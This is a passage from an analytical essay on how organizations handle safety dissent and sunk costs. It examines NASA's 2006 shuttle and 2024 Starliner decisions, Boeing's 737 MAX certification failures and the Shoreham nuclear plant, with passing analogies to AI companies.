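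The dispute came up again at the flight readiness review in June. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both voted to wait for a redesign. Spaceflight Now reported that they declined to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness, and that this would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally classified as an unacceptable risk. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) described similar objections from a safety panel at the Marshall center and a propulsion group drawn from three NASA centers. The propulsion group wrote that a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program".

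Griffin approved the launch anyway and explained himself in public the same day. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reported that he did not accept the "probable/catastrophic" rating for the ramps. NASA also had to finish the space station before the Bush administration's 2010 deadline for retiring the shuttle, and every delay left less time for the remaining flights. Finally, he argued that foam threatened the vehicle but not the crew, because if it damaged *Discovery*, the astronauts could stay on the station until another shuttle fetched them.

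Some of the disagreement about the rating may have come from thinking about different periods. If each flight has a probability *q* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* flights is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* were 1 percent, the risk over 15 flights would be about 14 percent, which is alarming and fits the propulsion group's phrase about the life of the programme. Over the three flights that a redesign might take, the risk would be about 3 percent. An engineer who rated the ramps for the whole programme and an administrator who planned to replace them soon could therefore agree about the foam and still choose different labels.

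Griffin's argument about the crew was more important, and the dissenters accepted it. In a joint statement that NASA (2006) published two days after the review, O'Connor and Scolese said they still wanted a redesign first but did not think the foam threatened the crew's safe return. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that both relied on the crew being able to shelter in the station until a rescue shuttle arrived. This plan had an obvious weakness, since the rescue shuttle would have launched with the same kind of ramps that had just damaged *Discovery*. The crew would also have had to find the damage, although by 2006 they had a camera boom for inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which *Columbia*'s crew had lacked.

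*Discovery* launched in July and came back safely. Its return is very weak evidence that Griffin was right, because at a risk of 1 percent, 99 out of 100 such launches would end well. Given what he knew at the time, his decision seems defensible, though not comfortable. He had a real plan for protecting the crew, and he had considered the consequences of being wrong. According to Spaceflight Now, he said at the review that if NASA lost another shuttle, he would move to shut the programme down. Losing *Discovery* would therefore have ended the station work he was taking the risk for.

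Formal power gave O'Connor and Scolese a recorded dissent and a public explanation from the man who overruled them. This was a large improvement on 1986, when the top officials in the launch decision had not heard that Thiokol's engineers objected. But the power was not a veto. The board had wanted the technical authority to verify launch readiness independently, and in 2006 the shuttle flew even though the chief engineer declined to do so. The case still doesn't settle how strong the power was, because nobody found out what would have happened if the two men had objected to the flight. In a transcript published by SpaceRef, a NASA official told reporters that they recommended against flying but "do not object to us flying".

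### Bringing Starliner home empty, 2024

In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would have a second spacecraft if one was out of service. SpaceX's Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner first did so on 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams left on a test flight planned to last about eight days. As it approached the station, five of the small thrusters that steered the capsule failed, and it could no longer move forward. Four of them recovered and Starliner docked, but NASA had to decide whether the two astronauts should ride home in it.

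Ground tests suggested that heat made a Teflon part inside the thrusters swell and block the flow of propellant. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* reports that engineers could not determine how much use the thrusters would withstand during the return. At the start of August, Boeing had publicly said it was confident in the spacecraft. On 24 August NASA chose to send Starliner back without a crew, and it landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later.

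This was a good decision given what NASA knew in August. Nobody could quantify the risk of further failures, and a Dragon could bring the crew home. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) added that the astronauts had already completed every part of the test that required a crew. In Carlsmith's terms, the alternative was worth nearly as much as a successful crewed landing. Most of the burden fell on Wilmore and Williams, who did not get home until March 2025, on two colleagues who lost their seats to them, and on Boeing, which had already recorded $1.6 billion in losses on the programme.

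Another thruster failed during the descent, and the panel thought this confirmed the wisdom of the decision. The failure is weak confirmation, because that thruster was in the crew capsule and had a different design from the service module thrusters that had caused the debate. NASA's reasons would have been just as good if every thruster had worked.

### Two accounts of the same argument

The panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress on safety, had sat in on some of the reviews. It wrote in January 2025 that technical authorities had an appropriate voice. It also said that NASA had demanded proof that a crewed return was safe instead of making dissenters prove it was dangerous. This matched what NASA's managers had told reporters. Steve Stich, who ran the commercial crew programme, conceded that there had been tension but said it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".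 Officials described the final decision as unanimous.

A NASA-appointed investigation team reached a much harsher view. Its 312-page report, which NASA released in February 2026, drew on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes several interviewees, including one who said there was yelling in meetings. Some felt NASA's engineers had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others thought confident managers at Boeing and in NASA's programme were lobbying, and one compared opposing them to pushing a rock uphill.

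This evidence calls for some caution because the interviewees were anonymous and were recalling a stressful summer months later. Jared Isaacman, the administrator who presented the report, was also criticizing decisions made under a predecessor, although the investigators had finished their work before he took office. But the report's details are specific, and the interviews reached people lower in the organization than those the panel usually dealt with. The two accounts may also describe different stages. The panel wrote that it had wondered early on whether NASA would fully consider using Dragon. The burden of proof plausibly lay on the doubters in June and July, and senior leaders then put it back on Starliner in August.

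The technical authorities certainly got a hearing, though often an unpleasant one. Officials said before the decision that nobody had filed a formal dissent, because there was no decision yet to dissent from. The decision was then unanimous, so nobody had reason to try a veto. The case therefore shows that NASA could stop when its leaders were unsure, but not that its safety engineers could have stopped a crewed return that the leaders wanted.

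### The decisions before launch

The technical authority did less well before Starliner's crewed launch. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Aerospace America reported Isaacman as saying that the investigations of these flights often stopped before finding the real cause and sometimes accepted a problem as an unexplained anomaly. NASA then agreed to fly a crew without determining whether the thrusters could withstand the heat they would face.

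NASA had also waived a requirement on how many of the crew capsule's thrusters could fail without endangering the flight. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not tell how NASA had made this decision, apparently without supporting flight or test data. When the capsule thruster failed during the descent, only one working thruster remained for that direction of movement, and the investigators concluded that losing it would have killed a crew. The *Columbia* board had wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from programmes. Either a technical authority approved this waiver without insisting on the evidence, despite its independence, or none did and its formal power had little effect in practice.

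It was still unclear who could decide what once the spacecraft was in orbit. Boeing led one team that reviewed the data, while a separate NASA board asked for more analysis. After the docking, NASA did not declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", either of which would have established who was in charge of resolving the problem. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that a prompt declaration would have dramatically improved communication about who had the authority to decide. According to NASA, the panel's next annual report recommended requiring such declarations promptly. NASA did classify the flight as a Type A mishap in 2026. That category includes the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, but it also covers any accident that causes more than $2 million of damage, so the classification alone doesn't show how close the crew came to dying.

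The investigators attributed part of the trouble to the contract. Because NASA was buying a transport service, it took a hands-off approach to Boeing and never learned enough about the spacecraft to judge it confidently. Even an independent engineer with the power to refuse to sign needs test results to support an objection, and a supplier that controls those results can make the objection look like guesswork.

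The team also blamed NASA's wish to have two working suppliers, and NASA accepted that this goal had influenced engineering decisions, especially during and just after the flight. Isaacman has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and fix the technical causes, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) puts the next crewed flight no earlier than 2028. Yet the two-supplier policy also made the safe choice possible in 2024, when NASA could leave Starliner's seats empty because it had Dragon. Griffin had no other vehicle in 2006 that could finish the station.

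## Boeing's 737 MAX: incentives that worked against raising concerns

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. People at Boeing had asked about this weakness in 2015 and 2016, before the aircraft carried any passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had trouble judging the 737 MAX, as NASA did with Starliner, because Boeing controlled much of the evidence. The FAA had also handed most of the checking to Boeing employees.

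The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records. They were making a case for stricter oversight and chose which messages to quote, so the quoted documents are better evidence than the staff's descriptions of them.

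### Why Boeing changed an old aircraft

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a small airliner with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, a 1960s design. He expected Boeing to build a new aircraft instead. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By July Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

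The 737 sits low, and the MAX's larger engines would not fit under its wings in the old position. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the aircraft more likely to pitch upward in some manoeuvres. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this tendency to pitch up. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

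The 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, but the MCAS software took its reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed so the aircraft would meet the FAA's stall requirements. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed, so the more powerful version went into service based on a safety analysis of the weaker one.

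### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Boeing made it a formal design objective that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, with no time in a simulator. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By January 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing as much as $391 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken 7 or 8 percent of that profit.

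Boeing had reasons beyond Southwest to avoid a simulator requirement. In 2014 it announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided the question. In 2015 its chief technical pilot for the 737 warned senior managers that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines, because there were too few simulators.

The aim affected later design decisions. Boeing obtained an exemption from a rule requiring a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Boeing staff had warned that installing one would add cost, delay and training. In 2013 an engineer proposed displaying a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might require simulator training.

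MCAS threatened the training goal. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the participants had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. Even if that is true, the minutes show people choosing their words to avoid scrutiny.

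Boeing already had a reason to train pilots from a simulator test in November 2012. The test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers recorded the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it.

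On 30 March 2016, within hours of approving the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. In August, the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that it expected to take about two hours. Boeing was now relying on pilots to react quickly if MCAS malfunctioned, although most of them had never heard of it.

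Boeing employees had personal reasons to keep the project moving. The company gave its technical pilots an award in September 2016 for developing the computer-based training. It gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options after the first flight for keeping to the schedule. A clock in a conference room counted down to milestones, like the screen saver at NASA. Boeing could see immediately whether employees had met a deadline or won a training approval, but a flaw they had missed might not show up for years, a problem that also affects bonuses at banks.

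This does not mean that Boeing knowingly gambled on a crash. The $391 million it would have owed Southwest was about 2 percent of the nearly $19 billion that the two crashes had cost it by January 2020. If Boeing had thought that skipping the training added more than a 2 percent chance of such a loss, paying Southwest would have been the better choice. Avoiding the training also helped sales, so the full benefit was larger, but anyone who seriously expected a crash would still have had strong reasons to stop.

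### What the doubters asked, and what happened

The committee's documents contain several warnings from before the first crash:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who did certification work for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, an employee with the same role raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concerns |
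| June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position |
| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft | The head of the 737 programme met him five weeks later, and Boeing continued to increase production |

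The 2015 and 2016 questions are impressive because they identified the mechanism of both crashes, but nobody had yet shown that the design would kill people. Experienced test pilots thought a crew could cope, though they are a poor guide to this because they know the aircraft far better than an ordinary crew does.

Pierson warned about assembly, but the crashes resulted mainly from the design, so his warning is weaker evidence that Boeing ignored the fatal flaw. It is better evidence of how a manager might respond to a request to stop production. Pierson testified that when he said the military would have halted production, the manager answered that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

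### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty replacement sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot riding in the cockpit had worked out that the crew could stop the nose-down movements by cutting power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

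A cockpit alert should have shown when the two sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing learned this in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, when it had already delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, and a working alert might not have saved either flight. But Boeing knew about the defect, so poor communication between departments does not explain why the company kept it from its customers.

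In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding them. Griffin had made a similar choice at NASA in 2006, when he accepted a risk for a few flights until a redesign was ready, but he had a rescue plan that airline passengers lacked. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

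### Why employees who certify for the regulator are in a weak position

The FAA has delegated some of its work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. Regulators elsewhere do the same, because the people who design an aircraft usually understand it best. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, so delegation can coexist with a very good safety record. But many of the aircraft flying then had been certified under an older arrangement, in which the FAA appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly.

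Boeing appoints and manages the employees known during the MAX programme as authorized representatives, under a system that the FAA introduced in 2005 and fully adopted in 2009. The FAA office that oversaw the roughly 1,500 representatives had about 45 staff, around half of them engineers. Boeing's advisers were intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's experts. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

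A representative who had doubts about MCAS worked for both Boeing and the FAA, but only Boeing paid the salary and decided on promotion. Reporting the doubts could annoy a manager, and keeping quiet often broke no rule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found four instances in which representatives did not give the FAA important information, and acknowledged that not all of these violated FAA regulations or guidance. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test. Outside auditors paid by AI companies face a related conflict of interest, though they have other clients.

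Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Business Insider, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that respondents named workload and schedule as major causes. The results gave Boeing a serious warning about the people the FAA depended on, but they cannot establish that fear kept anyone quiet about MCAS, because the survey covered Boeing's representatives in general. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, knew of the survey and told the committee's staff that they did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

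A representative who went to the FAA also could not be sure that it would hold firm. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings for another aircraft, the 787, without a layer of copper foil that protected against lightning, and did so before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's specialists rejected the change in February 2019, but their managers reversed the decision a week later after Boeing appealed. The FAA's head of aviation safety said that Boeing built the wings at its own financial risk. An FAA official who spoke to the committee in confidence saw this as a way of making refusal so expensive that managers would give in.

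### A silenced staff, or a review in which nobody saw the whole?

The argument that Boeing's culture silenced people rests on the survey, the awards, the rejected safety features and the effort to play down MCAS. It explains the treatment of outsiders well but fits the engineers less well, because several of them put their questions in writing and got answers. Their colleagues disagreed or thought the problem was tolerable, and the questions went no further.

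There is also good evidence that the review was badly fragmented. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he relied on the engineers, none of whom reported to him. Teal had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA also lacked a complete picture of MCAS until a review that began in January 2019. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* says that Boeing largely hid technical details from the FAA's engineers and that safety assessors at Boeing failed to flag fatal flaws.

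These explanations work better together. Vaughan's structural secrecy does not require anyone to hide anything, but at Boeing the wish to avoid pilot training gave people a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Fewer people examine a system that sounds minor, so the incentives helped create the ignorance. The failure with MCAS itself was mostly that warnings got lost. None of the messages the committee quotes shows anyone expecting a crash and approving the design anyway. Withholding information from pilots and the FAA was much closer to a knowing choice, though the people who did it may have thought it harmless.

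### The criminal case and what changed

The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, who had asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual. In November 2016, having just discovered in a simulator that MCAS operated at low speed, he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. If he was telling the truth, even the man who dealt with the FAA on pilot training had not known about the redesign for months. Prosecutors argued that he then concealed what he had learned. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had kept the information from him, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

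In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. The department and Boeing then reached a new settlement worth about $1.1 billion, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request. Neither Boeing nor any of its employees was convicted in the case.

The position of the representatives has improved somewhat since the crashes. In a 2021 FAA survey, 35 percent of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence (Aviacionaldia, 2021). Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reported that 24.1 percent of respondents to a later survey, commissioned by Boeing, had some concern about retaliation for reporting interference, and noted an improvement on 2019. In January 2024 the engineers' union proposed a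 programme, run jointly with Boeing and the FAA, to protect staff who report problems. According to the union, which gives only its own side of the negotiation, Boeing's counterproposal would limit oversight by both the union and the regulator (SPEEA, 2024).

The FAA's fines remain small beside the commercial incentives. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle years of quality and compliance cases, a small fraction of what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract. Shepardson reported for Reuters that in 2020 the FAA proposed a $1.25 million fine, alleging that Boeing had pressured employees who did the agency's oversight work. *Boeing Pays $3.1 Million FAA Fine Over Safety Violations* (Wood, 2026) describes a further penalty, partly over a 737 MAX 9 that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024. Moody's estimated that before the crashes Boeing was making roughly four to five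 times the amount of that penalty on every MAX it delivered.

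## The Shoreham nuclear plant: why failing projects keep getting money

The incentives at Boeing concerned money the company could still gain or lose. Money already spent can also sway a decision, even though no choice can recover it. In 1966, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the Shoreham nuclear power plant, on Long Island in New York, at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the plant closed without ever operating commercially.

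Those figures come from *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993). Almost all earlier research on escalation of commitment had been about individuals, so Ross and Staw studied LILCO to learn how it happens in a whole organization. The raw figures exaggerate the overrun somewhat, because prices rose almost fourfold over the period and LILCO made the plant 50% larger. After adjusting for both, the plant still cost more than ten times the estimate.

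Nobody was hurt at Shoreham, and outsiders stopped the project. Little is public about doubts among LILCO's staff. News 12's *Power of the People* quotes a man who says whistleblowers told him that fitting the larger reactor was like putting a truck engine in a Volkswagen. This is hearsay, and it doesn't show what LILCO's managers had heard. Shoreham is better evidence about why an organization becomes hard to stop once it has spent a lot than about staff doubts.

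### From $75 million to $5 billion

Ross and Staw think that different forces keep a project alive at different stages, starting with its economics, followed by personal justification, social pressure and finally institutional lock-in.

| Date | Cost | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $75 million | LILCO announces the plant |
| 1977 | Over $1 billion | LILCO moves the opening to 1980 |
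| Late 1970s | Nearly $2 billion | Federal regulators are ordering design changes |
| 1989 | Over $5 billion | The plant has been complete since 1984 but has never opened commercially |

The economics looked good at first. Demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10 percent a year, and the federal government was urging power companies to go nuclear. In 1968 LILCO enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts and planned two more reactors nearby, which delayed Shoreham and made it more expensive.

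When a project goes badly, the people who chose it have a personal reason to defend it. TheorizeIt's *Escalation theory*, a summary of Staw and Ross's earlier work, describes people who look for reasons to discredit the source of unwelcome facts. LILCO's managers could blame overruns on unproductive workers and changing federal rules. Both were real problems, so each overrun may have looked like bad luck rather than a reason to distrust the next estimate. But the cost figures don't show what motivated the managers.

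The social pressure came later. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, about 15,000 people protested at Shoreham and police arrested 600 of them. By then LILCO had defended the plant to investors, regulators and neighbours for more than a decade, and abandoning it would have meant conceding the argument in public.

By the 1980s LILCO's survival was tied to the plant. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later chaired the public authority that took Shoreham over, told News 12 that LILCO was constantly asking for higher electricity rates to pay for the construction. New federal rules required nuclear plant owners to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. In February 1983 Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo told state officials not to approve any LILCO-sponsored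 plan. LILCO finished the plant anyway. In 1985 it got federal permission to test the reactor at 5 percent of full power, and it spent the next four years trying to open the plant.

The stages are a useful guide to what to look for, but at Shoreham they overlapped more than the model suggests. In 1984, when LILCO had already spent most of the plant's cost, it still had an economic reason to finish. A single case that is famous for its overrun also can't show that other projects go through the same stages in the same order.

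### What the experiments found

Staw had tested the second stage, personal justification, in a 1976 experiment with roughly 240 business students. Each student played an executive at a company with falling income and two product lines. Some chose which line would get an extra $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen line had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two lines. Students gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

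This experiment launched a large field, but its result is less certain than its fame suggests. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated it with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. People gave a little more to the line that had done well, regardless of who had chosen it. The sample was big enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting quite a small effect. However, Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to justify their first choice briefly, as Staw had asked the responsible students to do. If defending a choice is what commits people to it, the omission could matter a lot, because managers have to defend their projects all the time.

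Other attempts have given mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the condition in which people were responsible for a failure. Some participants cut the funding, and the rest split it about evenly. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility probably matters in some settings, but the evidence is too mixed to base an explanation of Shoreham on it.

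There is stronger evidence that the money already spent itself sways people. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 48 students to imagine running an airline that had completed 90 percent of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. A rival had just started selling one that was faster and cheaper to run. Of the 48, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last $1 million to finish. Another 60 students were asked whether they would spend $1 million to develop such a plane from scratch, against the same rival, and only 10 (17 percent) said they would. The second group might have thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer repeated that version with a price of $10 million, and again 10 out of 60 said they would spend the money.

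Arkes and Blumer also asked two new groups how likely the plane was to succeed financially. The average was 41 out of 100 for the nearly finished plane and 34 for the new one. They call the higher figure inflated, though a project that is 90 percent complete does carry less risk of unexpected technical problems. A difference of seven points can hardly explain a gap of 68 percentage points in willingness to spend. If past spending does make people more optimistic, it could also affect how they judge safety. That would matter at an AI company whose testers report a problem after it has paid for a training run. But Arkes and Blumer asked the students only about the plane's financial success, not its safety.

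The same paper also reports a more realistic field experiment. Arkes and Blumer arranged for a theatre to charge season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8 at random. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in each of the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. The evidence is thin because the experiment included only 54 people and its one-tailed tests barely reached significance.

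Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid for a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip, expected to enjoy the $50 trip more, and could go on only one. About a third of the students in an economics class chose the $100 trip, although their textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. The share was much the same among psychology students who had never studied economics.

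### Why a past loss changes the next choice

Arkes and Blumer borrow an explanation from prospect theory, which describes how people feel about gains and losses. Each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose somebody has paid *p* for a football ticket and a blizzard starts. Going to the game brings enjoyment *g* and discomfort *c*. If *v* stands for how good or bad an outcome feels, they will go if

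$$v(g) + v(-(c+p)) > v(-p)$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a loss of *x* feels like −√*x*, the discomfort of the blizzard is a loss of 9, the ticket price is a loss of 16, and the game gives 3 units of pleasure. The blizzard alone feels like −3, which cancels the pleasure of the game, so somebody with a free ticket would be indifferent about going. Somebody who paid already feels −4 about the ticket, and the ticket and blizzard together feel like −5. The blizzard therefore adds only 1 unit of pain, less than the pleasure of the game, so they go. In the same way, a company that is already $3 billion down may find the next $500 million easier to risk than the first.

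Arkes and Blumer think people keep funding failing projects because they don't want to look wasteful. They quote a nuclear industry executive who planned to take advantage of this. Once the industry had enough steel and concrete in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us."

Researchers had already offered many other explanations for escalation by 2012. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 35 years of work on what makes it more likely. Pooling helps when single studies are small, but it can't fully correct for failed experiments that nobody published. The sunk-cost effect appears clearly across 98 measurements, though its size depends on whether people are deciding to use something they have bought or to finish something they have started.

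### When it makes sense to continue

When deciding whether to continue a project, a company should ignore what it has already spent and compare what the finished project would be worth with what it would still cost. A company that follows this rule can still spend far more than the project is worth. Suppose a plant will be worth $2 billion and should cost $1.5 billion. After spending the $1.5 billion, the company learns that it needs $1.5 billion more. Finishing is still $500 million better than quitting. If this happens again, the company will have paid $4.5 billion for a $2 billion plant, even though each decision to continue was right given the estimate at the time. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a simulation that likewise produces escalation without any decision error. In the example, the fault lies with the estimates, which a sensible manager should have stopped believing by the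 second overrun.

It also makes sense to carry on while the evidence is unclear. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people repeatedly decide how much to spend on marketing a software product. Everyone eventually got bad results, but people who had first received ambiguous results increased their spending, while people who had received clear feedback did not. NASA's engineers had similarly mixed signals about the O-rings. Carrying on becomes a problem when nobody has decided what would count as a clear failure.

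The objection about reputation is harder to assess. A power company that abandons a half-built plant may have to pay more to borrow, and its managers may lose their jobs. It is rational for the company to consider these consequences because they are still in the future. But they can make continuing worthwhile for the company and its managers even when it is bad for everyone else. In Carlsmith's model, the same can be true of deploying an unsafe AI system.

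People also make the opposite mistake and quit too early. Białek and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which sunk costs made participants more likely to continue in hypothetical stories, but the same participants showed the reverse effect in a task that measured actual behaviour. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, who ran experiments with innovation managers, treat giving up too early on a promising product as a separate error. Case studies tend to miss this error because nobody finds out whether a cancelled project would have succeeded. If a late, expensive project eventually works, people usually praise its managers for persistence.

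### What ended Shoreham

LILCO gave up on Shoreham because local governments kept refusing to take part in an evacuation plan, not because its managers concluded that the plant was unsafe. By 1989 it was clear that the governments would not change their minds. Opposition among Long Islanders had grown from 43 percent in 1981 to 74 percent in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. In February 1989 LILCO and Governor Cuomo announced a settlement under which a new public body, the Long Island Power Authority, would acquire the plant and close it. The New York Court of Appeals upheld the deal in 1991 in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. Cuomo*, and the authority bought Shoreham the next year for one dollar.

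The settlement also gave LILCO a way to survive. According to an audit by the New York State Comptroller, it required LILCO's customers to finance the company's financial recovery. Long Islanders paid most of the cost of the unused plant through their electricity bills. Ross and Staw's case therefore ended when LILCO could afford to quit, after outsiders had made continuing nearly hopeless. In Carlsmith's terms, the expected benefit of going ahead had collapsed and the alternative had improved.

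The county and the state had the power to keep the plant shut, but they didn't use it until LILCO had nearly finished building. A refusal in the early 1970s would have cost much less. Because Shoreham never ran at full power, its record can't show whether it would have been dangerous.

### What makes it easier to stop

If people keep funding failing projects to defend their own choices, the person who starts a project should not be the one who later decides whether to continue it. It is less clear how well this works in practice. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 study of changing who is responsible as having mixed results.

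Bringing in a new manager will probably help less than one might hope. Arkes and Blumer also gave students a version of the plane story in which the students had no role in the company. The share who wanted to finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 percent, but only 5 percent of a comparison group wanted to start the same project from scratch. People can be reluctant to waste somebody else's money too. A new manager also inherits the old debts, contracts and public promises, so the change does little to reduce institutional lock-in.

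There is little good evidence that making people answer for their decisions makes them more responsive to bad news. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared this with other ways of making people more responsive. Another team later repeated the accountability test, using materials and a procedure as close to the original as possible, and could not reproduce the effects (FORRT, *Deescalation strategies*).

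Planning ahead has worked better in the laboratory. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people decide in advance to stop and think carefully at a particular critical point. In three experiments, one based on a standard escalation task and two on poker, this made them less likely to stick to a failing course. A spending limit set in advance goes further by also defining what should count as failure. It is best to set the limit before anyone has a loss to recover, and to write down the reason for it.

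A limit still needs somebody to enforce it. LILCO repeatedly exceeded its cost estimates and replaced each one with a higher figure. NASA did much the same with its limits on O-ring damage. A limit is more likely to hold if raising it requires approval from someone who did not start the project and will not have to explain the loss.

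## Lehman Brothers and OceanGate: firms destroyed by risks their staff had named

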